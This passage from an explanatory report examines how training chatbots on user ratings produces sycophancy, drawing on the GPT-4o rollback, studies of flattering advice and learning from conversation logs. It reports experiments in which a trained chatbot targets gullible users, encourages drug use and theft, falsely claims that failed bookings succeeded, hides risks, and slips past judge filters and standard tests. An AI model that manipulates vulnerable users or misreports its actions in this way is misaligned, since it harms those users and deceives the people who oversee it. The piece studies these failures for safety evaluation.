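| Thumbs only | 0.09 | 29% |
| Both | −0.01 | 52% |

The policy agrees more often after either change alone, so measuring sycophancy directly would have revealed the increase both times. A developer who checked only which answer scored higher would approve each change and then be surprised by their combined effect.

### How sure is the cause?

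OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and wrote only that each change "may have played a part". To isolate the effect of the thumbs reward, the company would have to train the same model with and without it and compare the results. OpenAI reported no such experiment in either of its posts. It had seen cases where memory made sycophancy worse but had no evidence of a broad effect.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for The New York Times, give a firmer account. They write that OpenAI's teams examined the update and found that they had put too much weight on conversations that users liked. This fits what Meta found about thumbs-ups, which its researchers feared would teach a chatbot to flatter.

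The thumbs reward probably doesn't explain all of the sycophancy, though. OpenAI added it in April, but the version the company restored, which employees called GG, dated from late March and was already sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot "too sycophant-y and annoying". The simplest explanation is that the April update amplified an existing tendency. Some of that tendency could have come from ordinary preference data, since paid raters also favour agreement.

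In its first post, however, OpenAI described using thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback to teach its models in general, so earlier versions may have learned from clicks in some other way. OpenAI knew that GG had problems but kept it because going back further would have lost its gains in mathematics, science and coding.

### How the update passed its tests

For this update, OpenAI's engineers made many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different training recipes, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. They kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, and gave those to some users in A/B tests. Four employees said that users preferred the answers of one version, which came to be known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The rate at which people returned had become an important measure for the product team, led by Nick Turley.

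Before a launch, OpenAI also runs offline evaluations, in which it gives the model a fixed set of prompts and grades the answers. OpenAI says the April update generally did well on these, including the ones that tested behaviour. None of the tests it required before a launch tracked sycophancy. Researchers at the company were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

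The safety tests that could block a launch focused mostly on malicious users trying to get harmful help, but also covered high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide and health. Someone who wants praise for a bad business plan is neither malicious nor in obvious danger, so the tests were unlikely to cover such a case.

A suitable test would not have been hard to build. Anthropic had one in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues published tests that they had run on OpenAI's models.

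The A/B test had a different weakness. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, choices between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. The company had just trained the model partly on those clicks, so a good result on them mainly confirmed that the training had worked. Side-by-side choices and patterns of use are somewhat more independent, but all three measure whether people like the model, so all three will go up if people like being flattered.

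Averages can also hide serious harm to a few people. Suppose half of all users come back each day, and an update raises that rate by one percentage point for 99% of users but upsets the other 1% so badly that they never return. The average return rate still rises from 50% to about 50.5%.

People who are harmed may come back more often. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people were hospitalized and three died. Some of the users they describe came back every day for many hours, which would count as success on a measure of return visits. These cases can't be blamed on HH in particular, because it was available for only a few days. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though people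 who were already struggling may have used the chatbot more.

Before the release, some testers who talked to the model in informal sessions, which OpenAI calls "vibe checks", reported that its behaviour felt slightly off. The company had to decide whether these impressions justified holding back an update with good scores. It released the update because users had responded positively, and later called this the wrong decision.

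The two accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users with over-the-top language. Three employees told them that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal test reports, but the people who decided to release the update had stronger reasons to delay it than "slightly off" suggests.

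The public objected to a model that test users had liked. In its first post, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. People may enjoy a compliment at first but grow suspicious when they keep hearing it, and the appeal of warm chatbots did fade in the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues. After the release, people could also compare answers and see that the model called everyone's ideas brilliant, which a test user had no way of knowing.

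It's also possible that most users still liked HH. Hill and Valentino-DeVries say OpenAI's most vocal users hated it, and neither they nor OpenAI gives figures for everyone else. The A/B test may have measured average approval correctly, in which case a longer or larger test of the same kind would also have supported the release.

### What flattery does to people's judgement

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in Science, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agreeable chatbot does harm even if users like it. They looked at sycophancy about people's actions, such as telling someone they were right to lie to a friend. Most earlier research had looked at agreement with factual errors.

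The researchers first compared 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others with human judgements. An AI judge classified each answer by whether it affirmed what the user had done or planned to do. On 3,027 general requests for advice, people affirmed the user's action 39% of the time, while the models averaged about 87%.

The paper's summary describes this gap as "49% more often", meaning 49 percentage points, as a chart reproduced by The Decoder shows. The phrase could easily be misread as a rise from 39% to 58%. The gap ranges from 38 points for the least sycophantic model to 55 for the most.

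These rates exclude answers that took no explicit position. For the typical model, only 885 of the 3,027 answers counted, so it's more accurate to say that models usually sided with the user when they took a side.

The models also answered 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong, and the models affirmed the writer's actions in 51% of cases. The human rate is 0% because of how the posts were chosen, so any affirmation by a model counts as sycophancy, even if the model misread the story. The models affirmed 47% of statements describing harmful, deceptive or illegal actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

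Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined themselves in one of the Reddit disputes and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their actions. One of these also varied whether the reply was warm or neutral, and the other whether participants believed it came from a person or an AI. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. The table gives the estimated effects of sycophantic replies compared with critical ones, in points on seven-point scales.

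| Outcome | Imagined dispute, tone varied | Imagined dispute, source varied | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or repair things | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the answers | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Intention to use the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The effects on judgement were smaller for real conflicts, where people presumably already had firmer views. Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had received critical advice, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received sycophantic advice.

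People who talked to the sycophantic chatbot also trusted it more, and often described it as objective or fair. A warm tone did not significantly change the effects on judgement, so removing the gushing language from a sycophantic answer would probably not prevent them. Participants rated advice lower when they thought it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much.

The study compared endorsement only with criticism, because the researchers found that people often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people more willing to apologise, rather than from flattery making them less willing. The researchers also heard only one side of the real conflicts, and some participants may well have been in the right. The study measured people's intentions immediately afterwards, so it doesn't show whether they later apologised.

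### What this means for ratings

These doubts matter less for judging the value of ratings. A developer who trains on ratings only needs to know which of two answers people rate higher, and in all three experiments people gave the higher rating to the answer that left them more convinced of their own side. In the Reddit disputes, most outsiders had judged that side to be wrong.

Raters in earlier cases gave high marks to wrong answers partly because they couldn't find the error. Someone asking about their own quarrel is even less able to judge the answer, because it affects how they see themselves and they may never hear the other person's version. Users' ratings are therefore a poor measure of the quality of personal advice, although the same users may accurately rate a recipe or code that they can try out.

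The preference for the sycophantic chatbot is modest. The standard deviation of the quality ratings, estimated from the published confidence interval for the real conflicts, was about 1.4 points. If the ratings roughly followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot would rate it higher than a randomly chosen person rated the non-sycophantic one about 59% of the time. This is close to the 56% preference for agreement in the earlier example, and training with a weak KL penalty could amplify it in the same way.

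The estimate is rough, because each participant talked to only one chatbot and never chose between two. A developer's other rewards can also counteract the preference. OpenAI believes its own rewards did so until the April update weakened them.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that developers have little incentive to reduce sycophancy, because it encourages people to use their products. They think market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem, and suggest that regulators could require tests for sycophancy before a model is released. The GPT-4o episode is partly a counterexample, since users' complaints made OpenAI reverse the update in four days. But those users were objecting to obvious flattery. Participants in the study often mistook agreement for objectivity, so a subtler version of HH might have caused much less protest.

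### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to expert testers' impressions, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. In its first post, it also promised to revise how it collects feedback, giving heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

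The clearest evidence of change is in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report for the model that replaced GPT-4o as the default that August. OpenAI graded the model's answers for sycophancy on conversations resembling real use, and used the grade as a reward in training. This broadly resembles the penalty on agreement that Shapira and colleagues proposed. OpenAI had concluded that system prompts, its emergency fix in April, were easy to change but had less effect than further training.

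| Model | Sycophancy score on fixed prompts (lower is better) | Change among real users, compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.145 | – |
| GPT-5, fast model | 0.052 | −69% for free users, −75% for paying users |
| GPT-5, reasoning model | 0.040 | – |

The comparison used the latest GPT-4o at the time, not the version OpenAI had withdrawn. It is also unclear from the card's section on sycophancy whether the same grader produced both the training reward and the test scores. If it did, some of the improvement on fixed prompts could come from over-optimising for that grader. The results from real users are more reassuring because they come from a random sample of live answers, though they were preliminary and also depended on how OpenAI defined sycophancy.

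Some users complained that GPT-5 was colder and said they felt they had lost a friend. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in October 2025 and told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. The goal in a linked memo was to raise the number of daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI also let customers choose among several personalities. The company had added a measure of sycophancy to its training and testing, but it was still under pressure to raise the figures on which HH had done well.

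Much of OpenAI's later reporting concerns users in distress. In October 2025, the company reported that work with more than 170 mental health experts had reduced inadequate responses in such conversations by 65% to 80%. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) includes mental health tests in which simulated users hold long conversations with the model. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the same approach and adds tests for emotional reliance and self-harm. It reports that Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in all three areas.

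These problems only partly overlap with sycophancy. A chatbot can respond well to someone in crisis and still tell a healthy person that a foolish plan is brilliant.

The Astra card also describes a safer use of user feedback. OpenAI collected conversations in which users had reported a factual error, gave them to the new model, and checked whether it repeated the error or made others. OpenAI used the reports to find difficult cases, not to decide which answers were good.

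### How sycophantic the models were in 2026

Recent OpenAI models do very well on the older sycophancy tests. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) found sycophancy rates between 0% and about 7% for GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, on questions modelled on those of Sharma and colleagues. The paper treats these low rates as a sign that the tests are now too easy to show differences between current models.

The same model can score very differently on a harder test. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 also scored close to zero on the older questions. But when it answered ten Reddit posts by people who were in the wrong, it accepted their misleading framing of the dispute half the time. Ten posts are too few for the exact figure to mean much, but the result shows why a developer can't rely on factual questions alone.

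*Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026) tested AI tutors under several kinds of pressure, with 42 cases in each test. GPT-5.2 was sycophantic in 14% to 21% of cases under pressure from a claim of authority. Under social and emotional pressure, the rate was 26% in one test but 5% and 7% in two others. With so few cases, 26% is compatible with a true rate from about 15% to 41%.

Journalists' informal tests of ChatGPT give a similar impression. In *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*, from TechRadar, the chatbot challenged most of the dubious opinions, but the start of its answer changed with the user's view. It agreed with only "part of" the claim that social media had made people happier, and answered "Broadly, yes" to the opposite claim in a new conversation. In *I tried arguing with AI about climate change*, also from TechRadar, a reporter invented studies and threatened to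 leave. ChatGPT kept to the scientific consensus but apologised for having been "too defensive".

The evidence from 2026 therefore suggests that OpenAI's models rarely agree with a simple false claim but still make concessions under social pressure. It doesn't show how much they have improved since GPT-5, because each test uses its own definition and scale. Many researchers also test models outside ChatGPT. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), which includes GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra among its 11 models, sends each request separately, with nothing stored from earlier ones. This makes the comparisons cleaner but leaves out the memory of past conversations, which OpenAI suspected had made some of GPT-4o's flattery worse.

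## Simulated users who can be manipulated

The April 2025 update to GPT-4o flattered people so indiscriminately that users noticed within days. A chatbot that flattered only the people who rewarded it would be much harder to detect. Williams, Carroll and colleagues had already produced one in 2024 by training a chatbot on simulated users' ratings (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*).

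The researchers began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained open model from Meta that rarely misbehaved. In each round, the model talked with simulated users, and a second language model rated its replies from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. The researchers counted the top sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-ups and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-downs, and ignored the rest. They trained the chatbot on these labels with KTO, which doesn't need preference pairs, and used the new version for the next round. They continued until the ratings stopped rising, then tested the version with the highest ratings, since a company would probably choose that one.

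The researchers ranked the conversations because the rating model was very bad at giving feedback only occasionally, as real users do. Ranking made feedback unrealistically frequent, with one conversation in eight getting a label. Meta AI's users gave a heart to about one message in a thousand.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 130,000 opening situations for the experiments. The chatbot never saw the same one twice in a run, so it had to learn general habits instead of memorising replies.

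### What the chatbot learned

In a therapy-like setting, users described one of 12 problems, such as gambling, drinking or violence, and gave high ratings to replies that supported what they were tempted to do. The chatbot learned to encourage them. When a pharmacist with a lottery addiction said she was thinking of selling medication from work, it called the plan clever and explained how to do it without anyone noticing.

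Other users wanted to book a flight, hotel, restaurant or event. The booking tool always returned an error that they couldn't see, and they tended to give low ratings if the chatbot admitted it. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had worked, to ask for more details as if nothing had happened, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea, for example because of the weather. The researchers made these tactics fairly easy to discover by telling the chatbot that users would not know about an error unless it mentioned one.

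In the third setting, users were unsure whether to do something risky, such as taking up smoking or neglecting their medication. Another model estimated how likely users were to go ahead after reading the chatbot's reply. In the simulation, users who went ahead had a good experience, which could lead them to rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot began to leave out the risks, and many more users went ahead.

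The last group asked political questions that revealed whether they were liberal, conservative, socialist or alt-right. The chatbot tended to agree with them before training, and afterwards it agreed with even the most extreme views.

These habits appeared within a few rounds, and some carried over to other tasks. The chatbot trained to advise people on risky actions also lied consistently about bookings, although its training included no bookings.

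### Why a small minority is enough

In these experiments, every user rewarded the harmful behaviour. That is especially unrealistic for therapy, since many people who ask for help with an addiction want the chatbot to tell them to stop. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy experiment with two kinds of user. "Gameable" users gave high ratings when the chatbot encouraged the harmful plan, and the others gave high ratings when it advised against the plan. The chatbot also received notes about each user, as if it remembered them from earlier conversations. The notes described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

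Even when only 2% of the simulated users could be manipulated, the chatbot learned to encourage those users' harmful plans while giving everyone else normal advice. Suppose a user who can be manipulated rates encouragement 8 and sensible advice 3, while any other user rates encouragement 2 and sensible advice 8. A chatbot that can tell the two kinds of user apart gets the highest ratings by encouraging the first kind and giving sensible advice to the second, however rare the first kind is.

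| What the chatbot gives | Rating from gameable users | Rating from others | Average if 2% are gameable | Average if half are gameable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible advice to everyone | 3 | 8 | 7.90 | 5.50 |
| Encouragement to everyone | 8 | 2 | 2.12 | 5.00 |
| Encouragement to gameable users only | 8 | 8 | 8.00 | 8.00 |

Targeting gets the highest average rating whatever the share of gameable users, because each group gets the reply it rates higher. No policy that treats the groups alike can match it. Choosing a reply at random, for example, would give an average between the first two rows.

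When 2% of users are gameable, targeting them raises the average rating by only 0.1 points compared with giving everyone sensible advice. This can still matter because training works on individual conversations, and targeting raises a gameable user's rating by 5 points. Suppose the chatbot starts out giving everyone sensible advice, and the developer ranks all the conversations together. Gameable users' ratings of 3 are then the lowest, so this 2% of users supplies about a third of the thumbs-downs.

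The researchers found that the harm to gameable users hardly depended on their share of the population. In a blog post, also called *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they argue that the number of examples from such users matters more than the percentage. Hillel and colleagues concluded much the same about malicious ratings. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, and 2% of them would be 10 million people.

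### How the chatbot tells users apart

A critic of the paper objected that the chatbot could more or less tell from the notes whom to manipulate. Micah Carroll, replying online as micahcarroll, agreed that this was a poor design choice. But he thought it had probably made the harmful behaviour harder to learn, because a safety-trained model is more careful with users identified as gullible.

Follow-up experiments, in which half the users were gameable, mostly support him. In one, the notes distinguished the two groups only by linking gameable users with the colour red and the others with blue. The chatbot learned to target the gameable users faster than it had with the notes about gullibility. So any detail that predicts how someone will rate a reply can serve as a cue, and the chatbot doesn't need to understand what makes a person vulnerable.

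Another experiment used no notes, and gameable users' messages differed only subtly from other users' messages. The chatbot struggled to tell the two groups apart after one message but did so easily after two. When the opening messages were also identical, so that the groups differed only in the rest of the conversation, the chatbot behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with other users.

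These results don't show that weak cues would be enough if gameable users were rare. With the ratings in the table, encouragement gets a higher expected rating only if the chance that the user is gameable is above about 55%. If half of all users are gameable, a cue that is 1.2 times as common among them as among others is enough to reach that threshold, but if only 2% are, the cue has to be about 59 times as common.

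If a chatbot kept the 75% and 20% rates in a population with 2% gameable users, about 13 in every 14 harmful conversations would be with users who disliked them. Those users' low ratings would probably push the chatbot back towards sensible advice for everyone. The result at 2% therefore depends on clear cues about which users are gameable. Real chatbots may well have such cues, since they can remember a lot about their users. Carroll also suggests that a chatbot could ask a question first and then decide how to treat the person.

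### Safety data and filters

The researchers mixed in examples from two public collections of judgements about helpful and harmless answers. This reduced the harm slightly in some settings but did little overall, even when these examples made up 75% of the training data. The examples probably include few gameable users, so a chatbot could learn to respond well in all of these examples and still treat gameable users badly.

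The researchers also used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to remove harmful conversations before each round of training. They tried giving the judge a simple instruction, a long list of principles and a five-point scale of harm. In another version, they used the rejected replies as examples of what to avoid. These filters often reduced the harm, but none was clearly the best and none solved the problem.

In the therapy and political settings, the judge caught most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot learned from the ones that passed. Suppose the judge removes every reply that scores above 2 for harm, and users prefer replies that score 1.8 to replies that score 1.2. Training then makes the chatbot slightly more encouraging, and the remaining data contains nothing that discourages it from going further. In the therapy setting, the judge eventually rejected almost every conversation. A company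 could use the same judge to block replies before users saw them, but blocking nearly all of a therapy chatbot's replies would make it useless.

The judge did worse on bookings and risky advice, where the harmful replies were less obvious, even though the researchers had told it that users couldn't see booking errors and that hiding one was deceptive. The chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and began talking users out of booking instead. That is harder to detect, because a user who decides against a trip won't later discover a missing booking, as a user with a false confirmation would.

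Researchers have since tried other remedies. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) mentions rewards designed to reduce deception and methods that use a model's self-monitoring. A reward for honesty might not help much with the booking problem, though, since a chatbot can discourage a trip without saying anything false.

### Why standard tests missed the harm

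The researchers gave the trained chatbots two of Sharma and colleagues' sycophancy tests, one on quiz questions and one on feedback about arguments, poems and mathematical solutions. They also tested the chatbots for toxic language by having them complete unfinished sentences.

| Training | Change in test results |
|---|---|
| Therapy, all users gameable | Slightly more sycophancy and toxicity |
| Political questions | More of both, especially sycophancy on quiz questions |
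| Therapy, 2% of users gameable | None |
| Bookings | None |
| Risky advice | Less sycophancy |
| Therapy, with safety data mixed in | Much less of both, though the harmful behaviour remained |

The paper originally described the effects as small even for the most harmful models. Carroll later conceded that this was wrong for the quiz questions, where the model trained on political questions had become clearly more sycophantic. The tests therefore detected some of the change, but the safety data improved the scores without fixing the behaviour, which could mislead a developer into releasing a dangerous model.

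The tests missed some of the harm because they were too narrow. Cheng, Yu and colleagues, who developed a broader sycophancy test called ELEPHANT, point out that earlier tests covered only agreement with beliefs that users state outright, and not replies that protect a person's self-image, such as telling a gambler that another bet would be brave.

The chatbot trained with 2% gameable users passed because the test prompts contained no notes about users, so it had no cue to behave badly. More prompts of the same kind would not have revealed the bad behavior. A random sample of its real conversations would be a better test, since 100 conversations would have an 87% chance of including at least one gameable user. But the average harm score could still look fine. If the chatbot scored 9 out of 10 with gameable users and 1 with everyone else, its average would be only 1.16.

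A developer could check for targeting by attaching different users' notes to the same message and comparing the replies. The researchers did this with a message from a man who had been off methamphetamine for three days and was tempted to take some. When the notes described him as overly dependent on the chatbot, it urged him to take the drug, but when they described him as open to other ways of managing stress, it supported his recovery.

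Carroll expected that adding such notes to the standard sycophancy and toxicity tests would make the results much worse. But testers would have to know which notes to add, and they wouldn't think to try one about a fondness for red. The developer would need notes from its own users, which outside testers don't normally have.

The chatbot's written reasoning was also an unreliable guide. When the researchers asked a trained version to explain its goals in a private scratchpad before replying, it nearly always claimed to be acting for the user's benefit, even when it was recommending drugs. In one extreme case, its notes included a statement that thousands of doctors were certain the user would die if he took methamphetamine. It still recommended the drug in 19 of 20 attempts, usually insisting that the doctors were wrong. In a few other cases, it openly planned to exploit the user. A reader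 of these explanations would often notice that something was wrong, but a model's stated reasoning may not reflect how it reaches its answers, so it is weak evidence of intent.

In 2024, Carroll knew of no suitable public test for manipulation. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) has since evaluated leading models in several environments, and *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) focuses on manipulation that targets people's vulnerabilities. Tests like these suit the problem better, but a test with invented users could still miss a cue that a chatbot had learned from real users.

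### How much depends on the simulation

The researchers wrote the users' preferences into the rating model's instructions. For example, they told it that a gameable user with a spending problem wanted the chatbot to affirm the decision to overspend. The experiment therefore shows what training does when such users exist, but not how common they are. Real people are also less consistent than these simulated users, and someone who welcomes encouragement to gamble today may resent it next week.

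Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of the settings were unrealistic, particularly the booking tool that always failed and the risky actions that led to higher ratings. They reply that their argument holds even if only a small share of users reward harmful replies. They expect some users to do so because people like validation, they often rate an answer before its bad effects appear, and a few may deliberately reward bad behaviour. In the booking setting, every user is vulnerable because nobody can see the error.

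This is a good answer to the objection that most people aren't like the simulated users. It's less convincing as a prediction about commercial chatbots, because companies don't train on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone. A developer could, for example, subtract a penalty whenever a safety model detects harmful encouragement. In the made-up example, encouraging a gameable user gains 5 points, so a penalty of 10 would remove the incentive if the safety model caught more than half the cases. If it caught 40%, targeting gameable users would still increase the reward. The outcome depends on how well the safety model detects harm, and GPT-4o-mini did this badly in the subtler settings.

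The researchers also found more harmful behaviour after training Google's Gemma-2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. All of these are small compared with the leading chatbots of 2026. More capable models may be better at working out what a user will reward, but they may also have stronger safety training, so it is hard to say whether they would become more or less harmful. The researchers expected longer conversations to make manipulation worse, but training on conversations of up to ten turns was too unstable to produce much more harm than training on one or two turns.

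The study also lacked a control model trained for the same length of time on ordinary feedback. Carroll agreed that one would be useful, but he pointed out that the chatbot still behaved well with the 98% of users who weren't gameable. That is fairly strong evidence that the ratings caused the harm, rather than the extra training.

### Evidence from outside the simulation

Williams and colleagues thought that Wen and colleagues' study of misled raters made their own results more credible, because it used real people. That support is now weaker because *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, which Williams's co-author Carroll helped write, found serious faults in the study's reading experiment. Carroll and the other critics still accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and they say this has happened in commercial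 systems trained on user feedback. But they consider feedback from paid raters an importantly different case. One reason, according to Williams and colleagues, is that a chatbot normally knows nothing about the rater who will judge its answer, so it can't tailor the answer to that person's weaknesses.

The GPT-4o episode supports the general concern about user feedback, but it isn't evidence that models target particular users. Users protested because the flattery was widespread. If the update had flattered only 2% of them, most users would have had no reason to complain, and the A/B test would probably have looked just as good.

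Williams and colleagues also noticed that two well-known cases of chatbots encouraging dangerous acts involved companies known to train on some form of user feedback. In one, a man died by suicide after talking to a chatbot on Chai's app. In the other, a chatbot from the companion app Replika encouraged a man who wanted to kill Queen Elizabeth II. The researchers thought the Chai conversation looked much like the output of their trained models. But companion apps may attract more vulnerable people than other chatbots, and journalists report the worst cases, so these examples can't show that the training was to blame.

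Some evidence about commercial models is more reassuring. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GPT-4o was notably more sycophantic than the newer GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Models were also less sycophantic about medical and mental health topics than about hobbies and social relationships, which suggests that developers have put stronger safeguards where mistakes are most dangerous. But these scores are averages, so a model could get the same scores while treating a small group of vulnerable users differently.

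## Learning from what users write and do next

Few users click a rating button, but many rephrase their request, point out a mistake or ask for something the answer left out. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, tried to train a chatbot on these follow-up messages. They used WildChat, a public collection of more than a million ChatGPT conversations from people who got free access in exchange for sharing what they wrote. GPT-4o sorted the users' messages into five types.

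| Type of message | Share of all user messages |
|---|---|
| First request | 27.1% |
| New request | 40.4% |
| Another attempt, with feedback | 26.5% |
| Another attempt, without feedback | 4.8% |
| Praise | 1.3% |

Excluding first requests, 36% of users' messages were new attempts with feedback. After the fifth turn of a conversation, the share was 83%.

Other researchers got very different figures from the same collection. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, found negative feedback in 17% of follow-up messages and positive feedback in 1%. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 34 conversations by hand and found feedback in the second message of 30.

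Much of the difference comes from what the two groups of researchers counted. One user asked what wearing a hood meant in a fictional world, then asked how its different social classes saw the practice. Jin and colleagues give this as an example of another attempt with feedback, which implies that the first answer was inadequate. Peng and colleagues treat relevant follow-up questions as a sign that the user was engaged, so by their standard the first answer was good. It's hard to say who is right without asking the user.

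Finding feedback automatically is also difficult. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, hand-labelled 223 conversations from another public collection and found 101 pieces of feedback, only nine of them positive. A language model flagged 134 pieces in the same conversations, of which 58 were correct. It found 58% of the feedback, but more than half of what it flagged was not feedback, though some of these cases were debatable. Liu and colleagues used a different model and a better prompt on full conversations. Of the messages they flagged, 61% contained feedback, but they found only 36% of all the feedback.

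### From a complaint to a preference pair

Suppose a user asks for a 2,000-word essay, gets a shorter one and complains about the length. In the main method Jin and colleagues tested, the language model receives its earlier answer and the complaint, and writes a new version. The new version and the original form a preference pair, with the new one labelled as better. The model then trains on the pair with DPO, using the conversation as it stood before the complaint, so it learns to write the longer essay the first time.

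The researchers also had a language model read each user's message history and list up to five points about how that person liked to be answered. They added this list, which they call a persona, to the prompt during training. In a sample of 5,000 users, 50% preferred long, informative answers and 36% preferred concise ones, so a single standard of quality would disappoint many people.

A second method handles requests that got no feedback. The model writes 64 answers to each, a reward model scores them given the user's persona, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a preference pair.

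The researchers kept the users' messages but replaced ChatGPT's answers with new ones from Meta's Llama 3.1, to avoid training Llama on ChatGPT's output. As a result, the users' complaints are about answers that are no longer in the data. If a user complained that ChatGPT's essay was too short, but Llama's replacement was already long enough, the complaint would teach Llama to pad. Many complaints probably still applied, since both chatbots make similar mistakes, but the replacement must have added some noise.

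The researchers removed much of the noise by discarding any rewrite that a reward model scored below the original, along with pairs that seemed to come from poor prompts. With this filtering, training on rewrites improved the overall win rate on users' own conversations by 23.4 points, compared with 2.5 points without it. The method therefore still depends heavily on a conventional reward model.

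### How much the feedback added

The researchers held out the last five conversations of each of 100 users for testing. OpenAI's o3 model compared each new answer with ChatGPT's original and judged which suited the user better, which followed the request better, and which the user would prefer overall. The table gives win rates against ChatGPT without personas in the prompt at test time.

| Training of Llama 3.1 8B | Suits the user | Follows the request | Overall |
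|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 38.2% | 30.6% | 32.5% |
| Rewrites made without the user's feedback | 52.5% | 41.3% | 46.3% |
| Rewrites guided by the feedback | 54.6% | 45.5% | 52.0% |
| Reward without personas | 52.7% | 43.3% | 47.9% |
| Reward with personas | 61.0% | 46.8% | 51.3% |

Rewrites guided by users' feedback raised the overall win rate by 19.5 points, but rewrites that didn't use the feedback raised it by 13.8. The feedback itself therefore added roughly six points, which is still a useful gain.

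Showing the guided version a persona at test time raised its overall win rate to 54.9%, but it followed requests slightly less well (44.5%). The version trained with persona-based rewards also lost about two points on following requests. A model adapted to someone who usually wants a detailed answer may give one even when they ask for something brief.

On standard tests, where the model knows nothing about the user, the feedback made little difference. On AlpacaEval 2.0, guided rewrites raised the length-adjusted win rate from 20.9% to 35.2%, while unguided rewrites raised it to 34.7%. Persona-based rewards reached 77.9%, compared with 77.0% for ordinary rewards. On Arena-Hard, ordinary rewards scored 0.1 points higher than persona-based ones.

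Ten people also compared answers and preferred each new version to the original Llama about 73% of the time. They didn't compare the new versions with those trained without feedback, so this study confirms that training helped but not that the users' messages did.

Jin and colleagues also report gains in reasoning, with the average score on four benchmarks rising from 26.5% to 31.8%. The largest gain was on GPQA, where accuracy rose from 26.3% to 33.1%. But the feedback came from simulated users. The researchers took 10,000 incorrect solutions to mathematics problems, in which people had already marked the mistakes, and generated comments such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error." The simulated users gave no corrections, but they always knew where the first error was, which a student who needs help often doesn't. The researchers also did not report results for a model trained on unguided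 rewrites in this experiment, so some of the gain may have come simply from a second attempt.

### Learning from praise and complaints in old conversations

The simplest way to use conversation logs is to imitate the answers that users praised. Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained models on about 8,400 such answers, and GPT-4 preferred their 7-billion-parameter model to the untrained one 78% of the time. But the untrained model had never learned to chat, and training it on the same number of randomly chosen answers gave a win rate of 75%, so most of the benefit came from training on any chatbot answers at all. Using KTO to add answers that users had called wrong to the praised ones raised the win rate to 79%.

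Praise can also reward the wrong behaviour. Liu and colleagues found that some users praised a chatbot for answering requests it should have refused, to encourage it to go further. They therefore concentrated on complaints and asked a stronger model to write answers that took them into account. Training on these answers helped with the short questions in the MTBench test but not with the longer, more complex ones in WildBench.

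A comparison of the answers suggests why. Even when a reward model was shown the user's complaint, it preferred the answer that took the complaint into account in only 48% of comparisons with a fresh answer from the same strong model. When it wasn't shown the complaint, it did so in 19%. The strong model could probably fix many faults without being told about them. Some complaints may also have added a new request, so an answer that met it would look worse as a reply to the original one. Jin and colleagues had better results when the model revised its own answers, perhaps because a small model needs more help to find its mistakes.

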